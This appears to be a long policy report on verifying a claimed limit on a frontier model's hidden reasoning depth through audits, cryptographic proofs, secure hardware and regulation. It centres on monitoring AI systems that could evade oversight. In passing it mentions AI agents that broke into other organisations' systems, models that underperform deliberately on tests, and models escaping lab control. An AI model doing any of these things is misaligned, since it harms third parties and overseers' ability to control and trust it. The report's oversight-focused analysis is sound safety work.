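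A depth review should be easier to publish than an explanation of why Anthropic's research has accelerated. Explaining the acceleration means describing Anthropic's methods, while the main result of a depth review is a ratio that reveals little about how the lab built its model. But Anthropic's redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A lab could try to redact a depth ratio on the same grounds, so the reviewer should get the lab to agree before the work starts not to redact it.

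### Auditors and their independence

METR and Anthropic negotiated their own terms, as other labs and reviewers do. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, wants common standards. In January 2026, he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading labs (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can verify a company's safety claims, including claims about systems that only its own staff use.

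The paper defines four AI assurance levels (AALs), which *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises:

| Level | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information |
| AAL-2 | Months | More internal information, such as staff interviews |
| AAL-3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information, with the aim of detecting deception |

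Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, and want developers of the most advanced models to move on to AAL-2. These levels are designed for audits of a whole company. An auditor could check a single depth figure much faster, but might still need the access that comes with a high level to check it properly. For example, only an AAL-4 audit aims to detect a lab that shows its auditors the wrong file. A lab could truthfully advertise that it had passed an AAL-1 audit even though the auditors had no real chance of catching that kind of deception.

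Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has compared audits of AI companies with financial audits. The comparison is encouraging in that investors rely on audited accounts without seeing a company's ledgers, much as the public might rely on a verified ratio without seeing the model's design. But financial auditors follow detailed accounting standards, and regulators can punish them for approving false accounts. Someone auditing a model's depth would first have to choose between two definitions whose results differ by more than a factor of two, and would have no professional body to consult about the choice.

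#### Money and access

Companies pay their financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid offending them. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs. It can afford this policy, with commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

METR uses significant amounts of free model access from the labs. It also needs their permission to do reviews at all, which is probably the bigger problem. A lab that dislikes one review can refuse the next. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

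Independent reviewers are also hard to find because few people know how to calculate the depth of a frontier model, and many of them have already taken sides. METR's technical staff now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who initially suggested that the news about Astra might be the worst development yet for AI safety. OpenAI might object to a reviewer with such strong views, but confirmation of its claims from Greenblatt would persuade other critics more than confirmation from someone with no record on the subject.

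#### Publication and security

Labs have sometimes accepted better terms on publication than Anthropic did in November. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. A depth survey could use the same format to cover unreleased models from competing labs.

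Reviewers also have to keep a lab's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Given these risks, a lab could reasonably insist that reviewers inspect its design only on its premises and take away only the ratio.

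### An audit plan for "within a factor of two of GPT-4"

Suppose OpenAI invited two reviewers to verify Pachocki's statement. They would first have to turn it into a claim precise enough to test, such as "On 3 September 2026, no near-frontier model at OpenAI had more than twice GPT-4's NLS depth, over a whole answer and at any setting available to staff or customers." OpenAI would need to accept the wording before the review began, because afterwards it could say that Pachocki had meant something narrower.

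The reviewers would then need GPT-4's depth, which OpenAI has never published. They could calculate it from OpenAI's files and express it as a multiple of an open model's depth. By Redwood's approximate formula, gpt-oss-120b has a depth of 36 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 2,952. If GPT-4's depth were 8,256, as assumed earlier, the limit for OpenAI's other models would be 5.6 times the depth of gpt-oss-120b. In the real audit, the reviewers would use the detailed method for every model, including the open one.

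#### Finding the models

OpenAI would list every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of March 2026. The reviewers would compare the list with OpenAI's training records, its internal test results and the models that employees can select in their own tools. If someone had left out a prototype because it had no product name, the reviewers would hope to find it in at least one of those places.

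The reviewers could calculate depth from configuration files quickly enough to do it for every model. Running the weights and counting how often each layer executes would be slower, so they might have to check only a sample. If OpenAI had 12 near-frontier models and described one of them falsely, a random sample of four would have only a one-in-three chance of including it. The reviewers should always check the most widely used model and any model that is unusually good at reasoning without writing out its steps, then choose the rest of the sample at random.

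#### Checking settings and memory

For each model, the reviewers would look for the largest number of loops the software accepts, not just the default. They would count layer executions on hard problems at the highest reasoning effort, in case the model loops more on those. They would check whether runs of a loop share a cache, and whether any internal numbers pass from one request to the next. That would settle what is in the "opaque reasoning state" that ARC Prize's testers could use but not read.

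The reviewers would hold separate interviews with the engineers who designed the architecture, the people who run the models for customers, and the researchers working on the next generation. They would ask each person the same question about the deepest model that person had used or helped to train. They would keep a private channel open after the audit in case an employee learned about a deeper model later.

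#### Reporting the result

If OpenAI's models happened to resemble the invented 60-layer model with a 20-layer loop, the results might look like this:

| Model and setting | Runs of the loop | NLS depth | Multiple of gpt-oss-120b | Multiple of assumed GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, default | 4 | 10,320 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Public model, maximum | 7 | 15,480 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Research prototype | 31 | 56,760 | 19.2 | 6.9 |

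The public model would be within the limit, even at its maximum setting, but the prototype would be far outside it. If the reviewers had agreed to report only on released products, they would have confirmed Pachocki's statement and missed the most important fact, which is the prototype's result. They should also publish the multiples, not just a pass or fail, because a small change in the counting rules could push a result of 1.9 over the limit, while no reasonable change would bring 6.9 within it.

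The public report could be short. It would list the multiples, the method, the date, the number of models covered, the kinds of access the reviewers had and anything they requested but did not receive. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, and reviewers who check depth should do the same. OpenAI could redact the layer counts, the position of the loops and how it trained them.

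The work would probably take a few weeks. One employee of METR and one of Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how it monitors its AI agents, and they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI is evidently willing to show critics some sensitive systems, though it may find an architecture harder to share. The reviewers would have to return whenever OpenAI built a significantly deeper model to keep the result current. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and they could repeat the check without waiting for an invitation.

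A lab determined to deceive could still train a model on computers the reviewers didn't know about, keep it out of the records and tell only a handful of employees. An audit like this would make that expensive and risky, but the reviewers would still rely on the lab to show them all its computers and genuine records.

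## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove a limit without revealing the design?

An audit works only if the lab shows its design to somebody. Cryptography could in principle remove that requirement, because it lets a lab prove some facts about a secret file without revealing the file. Researchers can now prove that a particular model with secret weights produced a particular reply. It is harder to prove that a model with a secret structure stays below a certain depth, and the best-known tool for proving replies, Anthropic's FlashProve, isn't designed to do that.

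### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment lets a lab fix the contents of a file without revealing them. The lab runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. The lab also can't feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint, so it can't swap the contents later.

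An outsider could guess an architectural specification from its hash, because there are few plausible specifications. If a lab hashed only the words "60 layers, width 8,192", an outsider could hash every likely combination until one matched. The lab can prevent this by adding a long secret random number, called a salt, to the file before hashing it.

A lab could already commit to all its specifications this way, at almost no cost. It could then no longer rewrite a specification undetected just before a reviewer asked to see it. But the fingerprint wouldn't show that the specification was accurate or that any model followed it.

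*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the proof itself. To prove that a calculation was done correctly, the prover typically writes every intermediate number into a huge table and commits to the table. The rules of the calculation become equations that the entries must satisfy.

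If the verifier checked every equation, it would see the whole table and do as much work as the prover. The prover therefore encodes the table as polynomials, and the verifier asks for their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at 1,000 points at most, so if the verifier picks one of 2⁶⁴ points at random, a false polynomial passes less than once in ten quadrillion attempts. The prover also mixes in random numbers to disguise the values it reveals.

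In practice, the prover gets its "random" points by hashing its own commitments, so it can't choose convenient ones. It can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source research prototype, on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A provider first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. For each request, it then produces a proof that a model with those weights gave the reply. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, reply and proof can run the verifier without the weights or a graphics processor.

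The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion of them per token. Help Net Security gives these figures for a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU):

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | about 110 tokens per second |
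| Size of one proof (1,024-token request) | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Overhead per GPU | about 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, explains that the prover reaches 110 tokens per second by working on 24 requests at once. At that speed, a batch of 24 full-length requests takes almost four minutes, so the proof would arrive well after the reply.

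Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the overhead figure is relative to the time ordinary software needs to process a prompt. Writing a reply takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead for a complete chat service is probably lower, but it is still far too high to prove every reply. At 72 times the cost, proving one reply in a hundred would add 72% to a provider's bill.

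Proof times have fallen quickly. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's average rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds.

#### What the proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the text in the window. The window holds at most 1,024 tokens, much less than a long chain of thought. The prototype also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token. Commercial systems use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests processed together.

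The difference adds up over a long reply. Solberg reports that the integer and 16-bit models chose different tokens at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if the mismatches were independent. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model at every position.

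A lab could serve the integer model itself, and Solberg's system, Sable, shows roughly how much this would lower quality. Its integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Sable proves every token, the random sampling and where the reply stops. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights.

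FlashProve's other option is a looser check that covers every token but allows some tokens that aren't the integer model's first choice. This is much less useful for verifying a limit on depth, because a deep secret model could write the reply and the shallower committed model might assign each token a high enough probability to pass.

A customer also has to know which model the commitment belongs to. Ticong points out that the fingerprint should come from a trusted party, not only from the service being checked. The customer must put some trust in the software too. Anthropic's team verified the protocol's security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast code all match. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services.

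### Proving the depth of a hidden network

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. To use it as it stands, OpenAI would have to publish Astra's layers and loops, which it wanted to keep secret. Outsiders could then calculate the depth with Redwood's formula. The proof would still be useful because it would show that actual replies came from the published design.

Such proofs have a known weakness to the Hollow-LLM attack, but it matters less when checking an upper limit on depth. In this attack, which Song describes, a provider advertises a large network but fills much of it with zeros or other trivial weights so that it can skip most of the work. This makes the model look bigger than it is, whereas someone checking an upper limit is worried that the model is deeper than it looks, and layers that do nothing can't push it over the limit.

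To keep the design secret, the lab would have to prove something like this:

*The lab knows a specification and a set of weights that match its published commitment. The specification's depth is at most D. A model with this specification and these weights produced this reply.*

The depth calculation is the easy part to prove, because Redwood's approximate formula needs only a few multiplications and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret result does not exceed a public limit D. For an irregular design, the lab could give each operation a secret level number. The proof would check that each number is at least one higher than the numbers of the operations feeding into it, that the numbering restarts only at readable text, and that no number exceeds D. If such a numbering exists, no path can be longer than D.

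Proving that a reply came from the model described in the hidden specification is much harder. A proof for a known network follows its layers in order, so the proof's structure reveals how many there are. The proof's size and the time needed to produce it can also reveal the number of layers. Infobae reports that Anthropic warns the time FlashProve needs to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

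One remedy is to make every proof long enough for the largest permitted model. If the maximum were 240 layers, a 60-layer model would need a proof with 240 slots, three quarters of them empty. That could roughly quadruple the already large amount of computation needed to produce the proof.

#### Song's partial solution

Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid that overhead by proving only a random sample of the calculations. In FlashProve-Next, the provider commits to the weights, the hidden prompts, the rules for choosing tokens and a hidden table describing each layer. The serving software runs normally, in floating point, and the prover then commits to a record of the calculation. A hash of that second commitment determines which parts it must prove. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the proof samples *k* parts, the chance of missing every error is (1 − σ)^*k*.

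Song's design handles some features of a commercial service that FlashProve leaves out. A FlashProve checker needs the text in the window, so OpenAI would have to reveal Astra's hidden chain of thought. With Song's design, the provider can commit to hidden reasoning and prove that the model used it.

But the system doesn't yet hide a design completely. The current version reveals the rough dimensions of ordinary models, and Song leaves for later work a layout that could hide any type of architecture. The system also doesn't check depth, because Song designed it to catch providers who substitute cheaper models. Adding a depth check looks feasible, since the layer table is already in the commitment. The maximum sizes the system publishes might also serve as a crude limit.

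A bigger problem is that the default tolerances let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. They are reasonable for catching a company that swaps in a cheap model for whole requests, but a lab could have a very deep model choose 49% of the tokens and still pass. Cutting the tolerance to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and the deep model could still choose almost a tenth of the tokens.

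Song has tested the method mostly on small models. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B, generating a reply took 5.5 seconds and proving it took about 570. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Song demonstrated only one component, with part of the weights public. Song has not yet completed the mathematical argument that the newest version of the method reveals nothing it shouldn't.

#### Cheaper substitutes

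A lab could instead prove a test result. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to prove that a model with fixed private weights achieves a stated score on public questions. A lab might prove this way that its model solves only 40% of a set of mathematics problems without written reasoning. The proof would rule out a false score, but not deliberate underperformance by the model.

Combining proofs with human review is probably more practical. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. A reviewer could calculate a model's depth from the lab's files and vouch for the commitment. Later, the reviewer could collect public replies and ask the lab to prove that the same model wrote them. Because FlashProve's verifier needs the architecture, the reviewer would have to check the proofs in confidence.

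That reviewer might not need zero-knowledge proofs, because someone with the weights, the full text and the random seed can rerun the calculation. Song cites DiFR, a method of this kind that could almost perfectly detect when a provider had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computation mainly when the people checking aren't allowed to see the model.

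### Secure hardware

Secure hardware could let a program read the secret design and publish only whether it meets the limit. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. An outsider can then check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip loaded exactly that program, a process called remote attestation.

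A lab and its critics could agree on a short public program to run inside a protected system. The program would read the model's configuration and weights, calculate its depth, and release only a ratio, such as 3.5 times the depth of gpt-oss-120b. The same system could then load those weights and answer customers. Because the program could read the model's structure directly, nobody would have to build a proof about a hidden structure.

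Secure hardware would also add far less overhead than a cryptographic proof. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which protection reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one.

AI companies already have a reason to develop this technology. Anthropic describes "confidential inference" as a way to process encrypted data that is readable only on servers whose trustworthiness can be proven. The aim is to protect Claude's weights from theft and to show users that their data stay private. A lab that installed such servers for security would already have much of the equipment needed to attest a depth figure.

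Outsiders would have to trust the chip maker to protect its signing keys, write sound firmware and prevent secrets from leaking through side channels such as timing or power use. That requires a lot of trust when the lab houses the machine and might want to tamper with it. Song adds that the GPU method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a lab with mixed hardware might be able to attest only some of its computing.

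The serving software is also a problem. If the lab runs the model on its own secret software, a signature shows only that some unknown program loaded. A signature on a public program is more informative because anyone can read the program. The lab could run its model on a public engine with a secret configuration file, but this might be slower. Publishing its own engine could reveal the design.

### Proofs about training

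A lab that uses Redwood's definition of depth must also show how it trained the model, because training affects which text counts as readable. A proof of training could help by showing that committed weights were trained on committed data using an agreed method.

Proofs of training are much less advanced than proofs of replies. Kaizen, an earlier system, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports one-off times instead of a time per step. For language models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, committing took 138 to 206 seconds, proving took 41 to 59 seconds, and verification took less than half a second.

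That is impressive progress, but these models are hundreds of times smaller than Maverick. An outsider would also need to know what a one-off proof covers, because a proof about the finished weights may not reveal the training history that Redwood's rules depend on.

Even a complete proof of training would depend on facts that mathematics can't establish. It could show that the training data matched a file the lab had committed to, but not that people wrote the file or could understand it. It would also cover only the training run the lab chose to prove.

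### From a committed design to a served reply

Suppose a lab with the invented 60-layer model wants to prove that its depth never exceeds 16,512, twice the figure assumed earlier for GPT-4. It commits to its weights and to a specification that lets the 20-layer loop run at most seven times, for a depth of 15,480. The lab could then use a future proof system that can hide the model's structure to prove that the model is within the limit without revealing the number of layers or loops.

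But the proof is useful only if it defines depth correctly. If different runs of the loop share a cache, the longest path can grow by 120 layers, or 10,320 operations, with each new token. It would exceed the limit at the second token and reach about 10 million operations after 1,000 tokens. A proof that counted one token at a time would still succeed. Because the verifier checks only the formula it receives, people would have to notice the shared cache and change the formula.

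Once the lab is serving the model, an operator raises the number of runs to 31 for difficult requests. A proof that allows only seven runs and strictly checks every token should fail as soon as the 31-run calculation picks a different token. But if the proof checks only one token, the lab could use 31 runs for all the others. The lab might also have committed to a specification that sets seven runs as the default but lets the software override it. The commitment therefore has to fix a maximum, and each proof has to show that the model stayed within it.

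The lab could also produce proofs only for the replies that comply. To prevent this, Song suggests having the lab commit to every reply first and then prove a random 1% of them. If the lab broke the limit in one reply out of 1,000, and the checker drew 1% of a million replies, the sample would contain about ten violations. If the lab broke it in only 20 of the million replies, there would be about an 82% chance that the sample contained none of them.

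None of this covers a model that the lab never serves. If researchers use a 31-run prototype only inside the company, customers receive no replies from it and so can't ask for a proof. The lab can prove facts about the models it has committed to, but those proofs can't show that it has no others. To rule out a hidden prototype, outsiders would need a trustworthy account of what all the lab's chips were doing, including any it hadn't mentioned.

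## What must labs tell regulators, and what can regulators check?

A regulator can demand records that a lab might refuse to show an invited reviewer. EU regulators can order OpenAI to hand over Astra's source code and weights, and can fine the company for a misleading answer. No US law in force specifically requires a lab to report its models' architecture. California relies instead on published safety policies, whistleblower protections and penalties for false statements. Neither the EU nor the US requires a lab to tell the public how deep its models are.

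### What EU law requires on architecture

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Every provider must keep technical documentation that covers at least the items in Annex XI of the Act. These include the model's architecture and number of parameters, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The annex also covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, but does not define architecture or mention layers, loops or depth.

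Providers don't have to publish this documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. National authorities can also obtain it in some cases. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office and national authorities to protect trade secrets.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. OpenAI has signed all of it, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Anthropic and Google among the other signatories and Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and can expect more questions.

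The code's *Model Documentation Form* asks all providers for two short descriptions of a model's design. For models with systemic risk, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, add two more:

| Item | Detail on architecture | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form: architecture | General description, about 20 words | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model | On request, but companies building on the model needn't ask |
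| Form: design | Key specifications and reasons, about 100 words | AI Office, national authorities | On request |
| Model Report | High-level description, and how it differs from the company's other models on the market | AI Office | By release |
| Additional documentation | Detailed description | AI Office | On request |

The form's example of an architecture entry is "a transformer architecture", which would be accurate whether a model ran its layers once or 30 times. Only the detailed description is likely to give the number of layers or loops, and the lab doesn't have to submit it until the AI Office asks for it.

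Another entry on the form could hint at whether a model runs its layers more than once. Providers report how much arithmetic the model does on a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. A transformer does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. If it ran all its layers twice, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁶. But a mixture-of-experts model that used 200 billion parameters once would need the same amount, and the form requires only the total number of parameters, not the number used per token. The AI Office would have to ask a follow-up question to tell the two designs apart.

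### Would a lab have to report recurrent depth?

A lab that has signed the code would probably have to report a change like Astra's loops, but it wouldn't automatically have to report the model's depth. The Model Report must contain information that helps the AI Office understand material changes in the risks from AI. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such information include a summary of "novel architectures that materially improve" efficiency or capabilities. The Information reported that looping improved Astra's performance, so looping seems to fit this example. OpenAI could reply that the design wasn't novel, because Geiping and colleagues had already published a similar one.

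That reply wouldn't help OpenAI much, because the report must also describe how a model's architecture differs from those of the company's other models on the market. Another of the code's examples is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so it should have reported any loss of legibility that contributed to this, whether or not looping was the cause.

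A company must normally submit the report by the day it releases the model. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days, which would move the deadline for a 3 September release to 24 September. If it does, the company must still promptly send an interim report covering material changes such as new architectures. The AI Office may therefore have known since September that Astra uses loops, while OpenAI was referring journalists back to Pachocki's post. The public can't tell whether it did, because the code asks companies to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Companies can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

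The code also covers Greenblatt's "dial". A company must update its report if it has reason to think a change has seriously undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give an increase in computing power during use as one example, and raising a loop from four runs to 31 would be such an increase. The company would have to finish the update before offering the deeper setting to customers. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, and outline how it expects to develop them over the next six months.

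Unreleased models are harder to cover. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But the full report isn't due until release. Recital 97 of the Act indicates that its duties don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that this exemption covers a very deep research prototype, though the argument would be weaker if the prototype was helping to train or build the models the lab sells.

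### What the AI Office can check

Until August 2026, the AI Office relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos but had not yet discussed access.

Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to use *Article 91* to demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly under *Article 92*. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

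These evaluators can get much more access than METR had in its study of Anthropic. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the European Commission require source code, weights, access to the machines that run the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Evaluators can inspect and change the system's state while they use it. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do.

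With this access, evaluators could run the same checks on Astra as an invited reviewer who had its code and weights, even if OpenAI objected. They would find it harder to discover an undisclosed prototype, because Article 92 gives access to a particular model, not to everything the company is training. The AI Office would first have to learn of the prototype from the company's answers or from an employee. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has set up a tool for whistleblowers.

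The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even through negligence. For example, OpenAI could be liable if an engineer carelessly gave the AI Office the default number of loops when it had asked for the maximum.

The AI Office began using its powers quickly. Mätzler dates its first formal requests to 24 August, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports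 that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

None of the published accounts mentions architecture. Legal experts also dispute whether the Act applies to those break-ins, so the AI Office may have to defend its authority in a case of obvious harm before it tries a harder one. Its authority to ask about Astra's depth should be less in doubt, because Astra is on the market and the Act explicitly names architecture.

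### What California and New York require

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists what the report must contain, including the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. The list doesn't include architecture, so OpenAI could leave Astra's layer and loop counts out of its system card without breaking this rule.

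SB 53 deals with unreleased models more directly than the EU code does. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. If the lab had assessed a deep prototype and found it hard to monitor, the summary might reveal this. But the state doesn't check the assessment, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

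A lab must follow its published framework, and outsiders can sometimes see whether it has. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish promised risk assessments for Astra. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* says OpenAI's May 2026 framework provided for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project could not find those levels for Astra or two earlier releases. OpenAI denies breaking the law and says it assessed the models under a different framework.

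The Midas Project could make this accusation without inside access because anyone can check whether a rating is missing. Checking Pachocki's depth figure would require inside access. He also gave the figure in a social media post, so the duty to follow a published framework doesn't obviously apply to it.

#### Employees who know the design

SB 53 bars labs from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who monitors Astra would probably qualify, but an engineer who designs its layers might not. Earlier drafts also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

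An engineer who falls outside this definition still has some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. But building a very deep model is legal, so the engineer would need to believe that the company had made an unlawful statement about the model or broken some other rule.

Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. It doesn't list journalists or private reviewers such as METR, so the anonymous source for the Astra story couldn't have relied on it. Nor could an employee who used the private reporting channel that Redwood Research wants reviewers to offer.

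#### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the governor's announcement, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could develop the expertise to ask about depth, but the announcement doesn't mention any duty to disclose architecture.

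### Federal access and the bills in Congress

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the federal government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice, noting that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

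Officials who have access to a model may not have access to its design. If they can only send prompts, they face the same problems as other black-box testers, though they can start a month earlier. Outsiders don't know what the officials see. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration was withholding details.

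Congress is considering three proposals that would go further, but none was law as of 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. An official could withhold approval of Astra until OpenAI explained its loops, which would give the company a strong incentive to answer quickly. But this requirement would do little about a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

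The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the most promising of the three for verifying a limit on depth, because evaluators working there every day could hear about a new design months before the company finished training it. They could also notice if the company's account of its models didn't match what its staff were using. Their value would depend on whether the final law let them read code and training records or only run tests. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it immediately, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028.

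### When is a technical claim unlawful?

A lab takes on some legal risk when it makes a claim about its model's depth, and it can avoid that risk by saying nothing. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. If Astra were really 20 times as deep as GPT-4, California's attorney general could argue that Pachocki's post was unlawful, because OpenAI relies partly on monitoring to prevent its models from escaping its control. The law counts such an escape as a catastrophic risk if it could cause enough harm.

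OpenAI could answer that a statement about a computation graph isn't a statement about catastrophic risk. It could also rely on the law's exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators originally proposed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly.

Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, without proving intent or a link to catastrophe. In 2025, it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text. Depth might matter in the same way to a business that bought access to Astra because it believed OpenAI could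 monitor the model, but most customers have never heard of depth. OpenAI could also argue that Pachocki was talking to researchers, not advertising a product.

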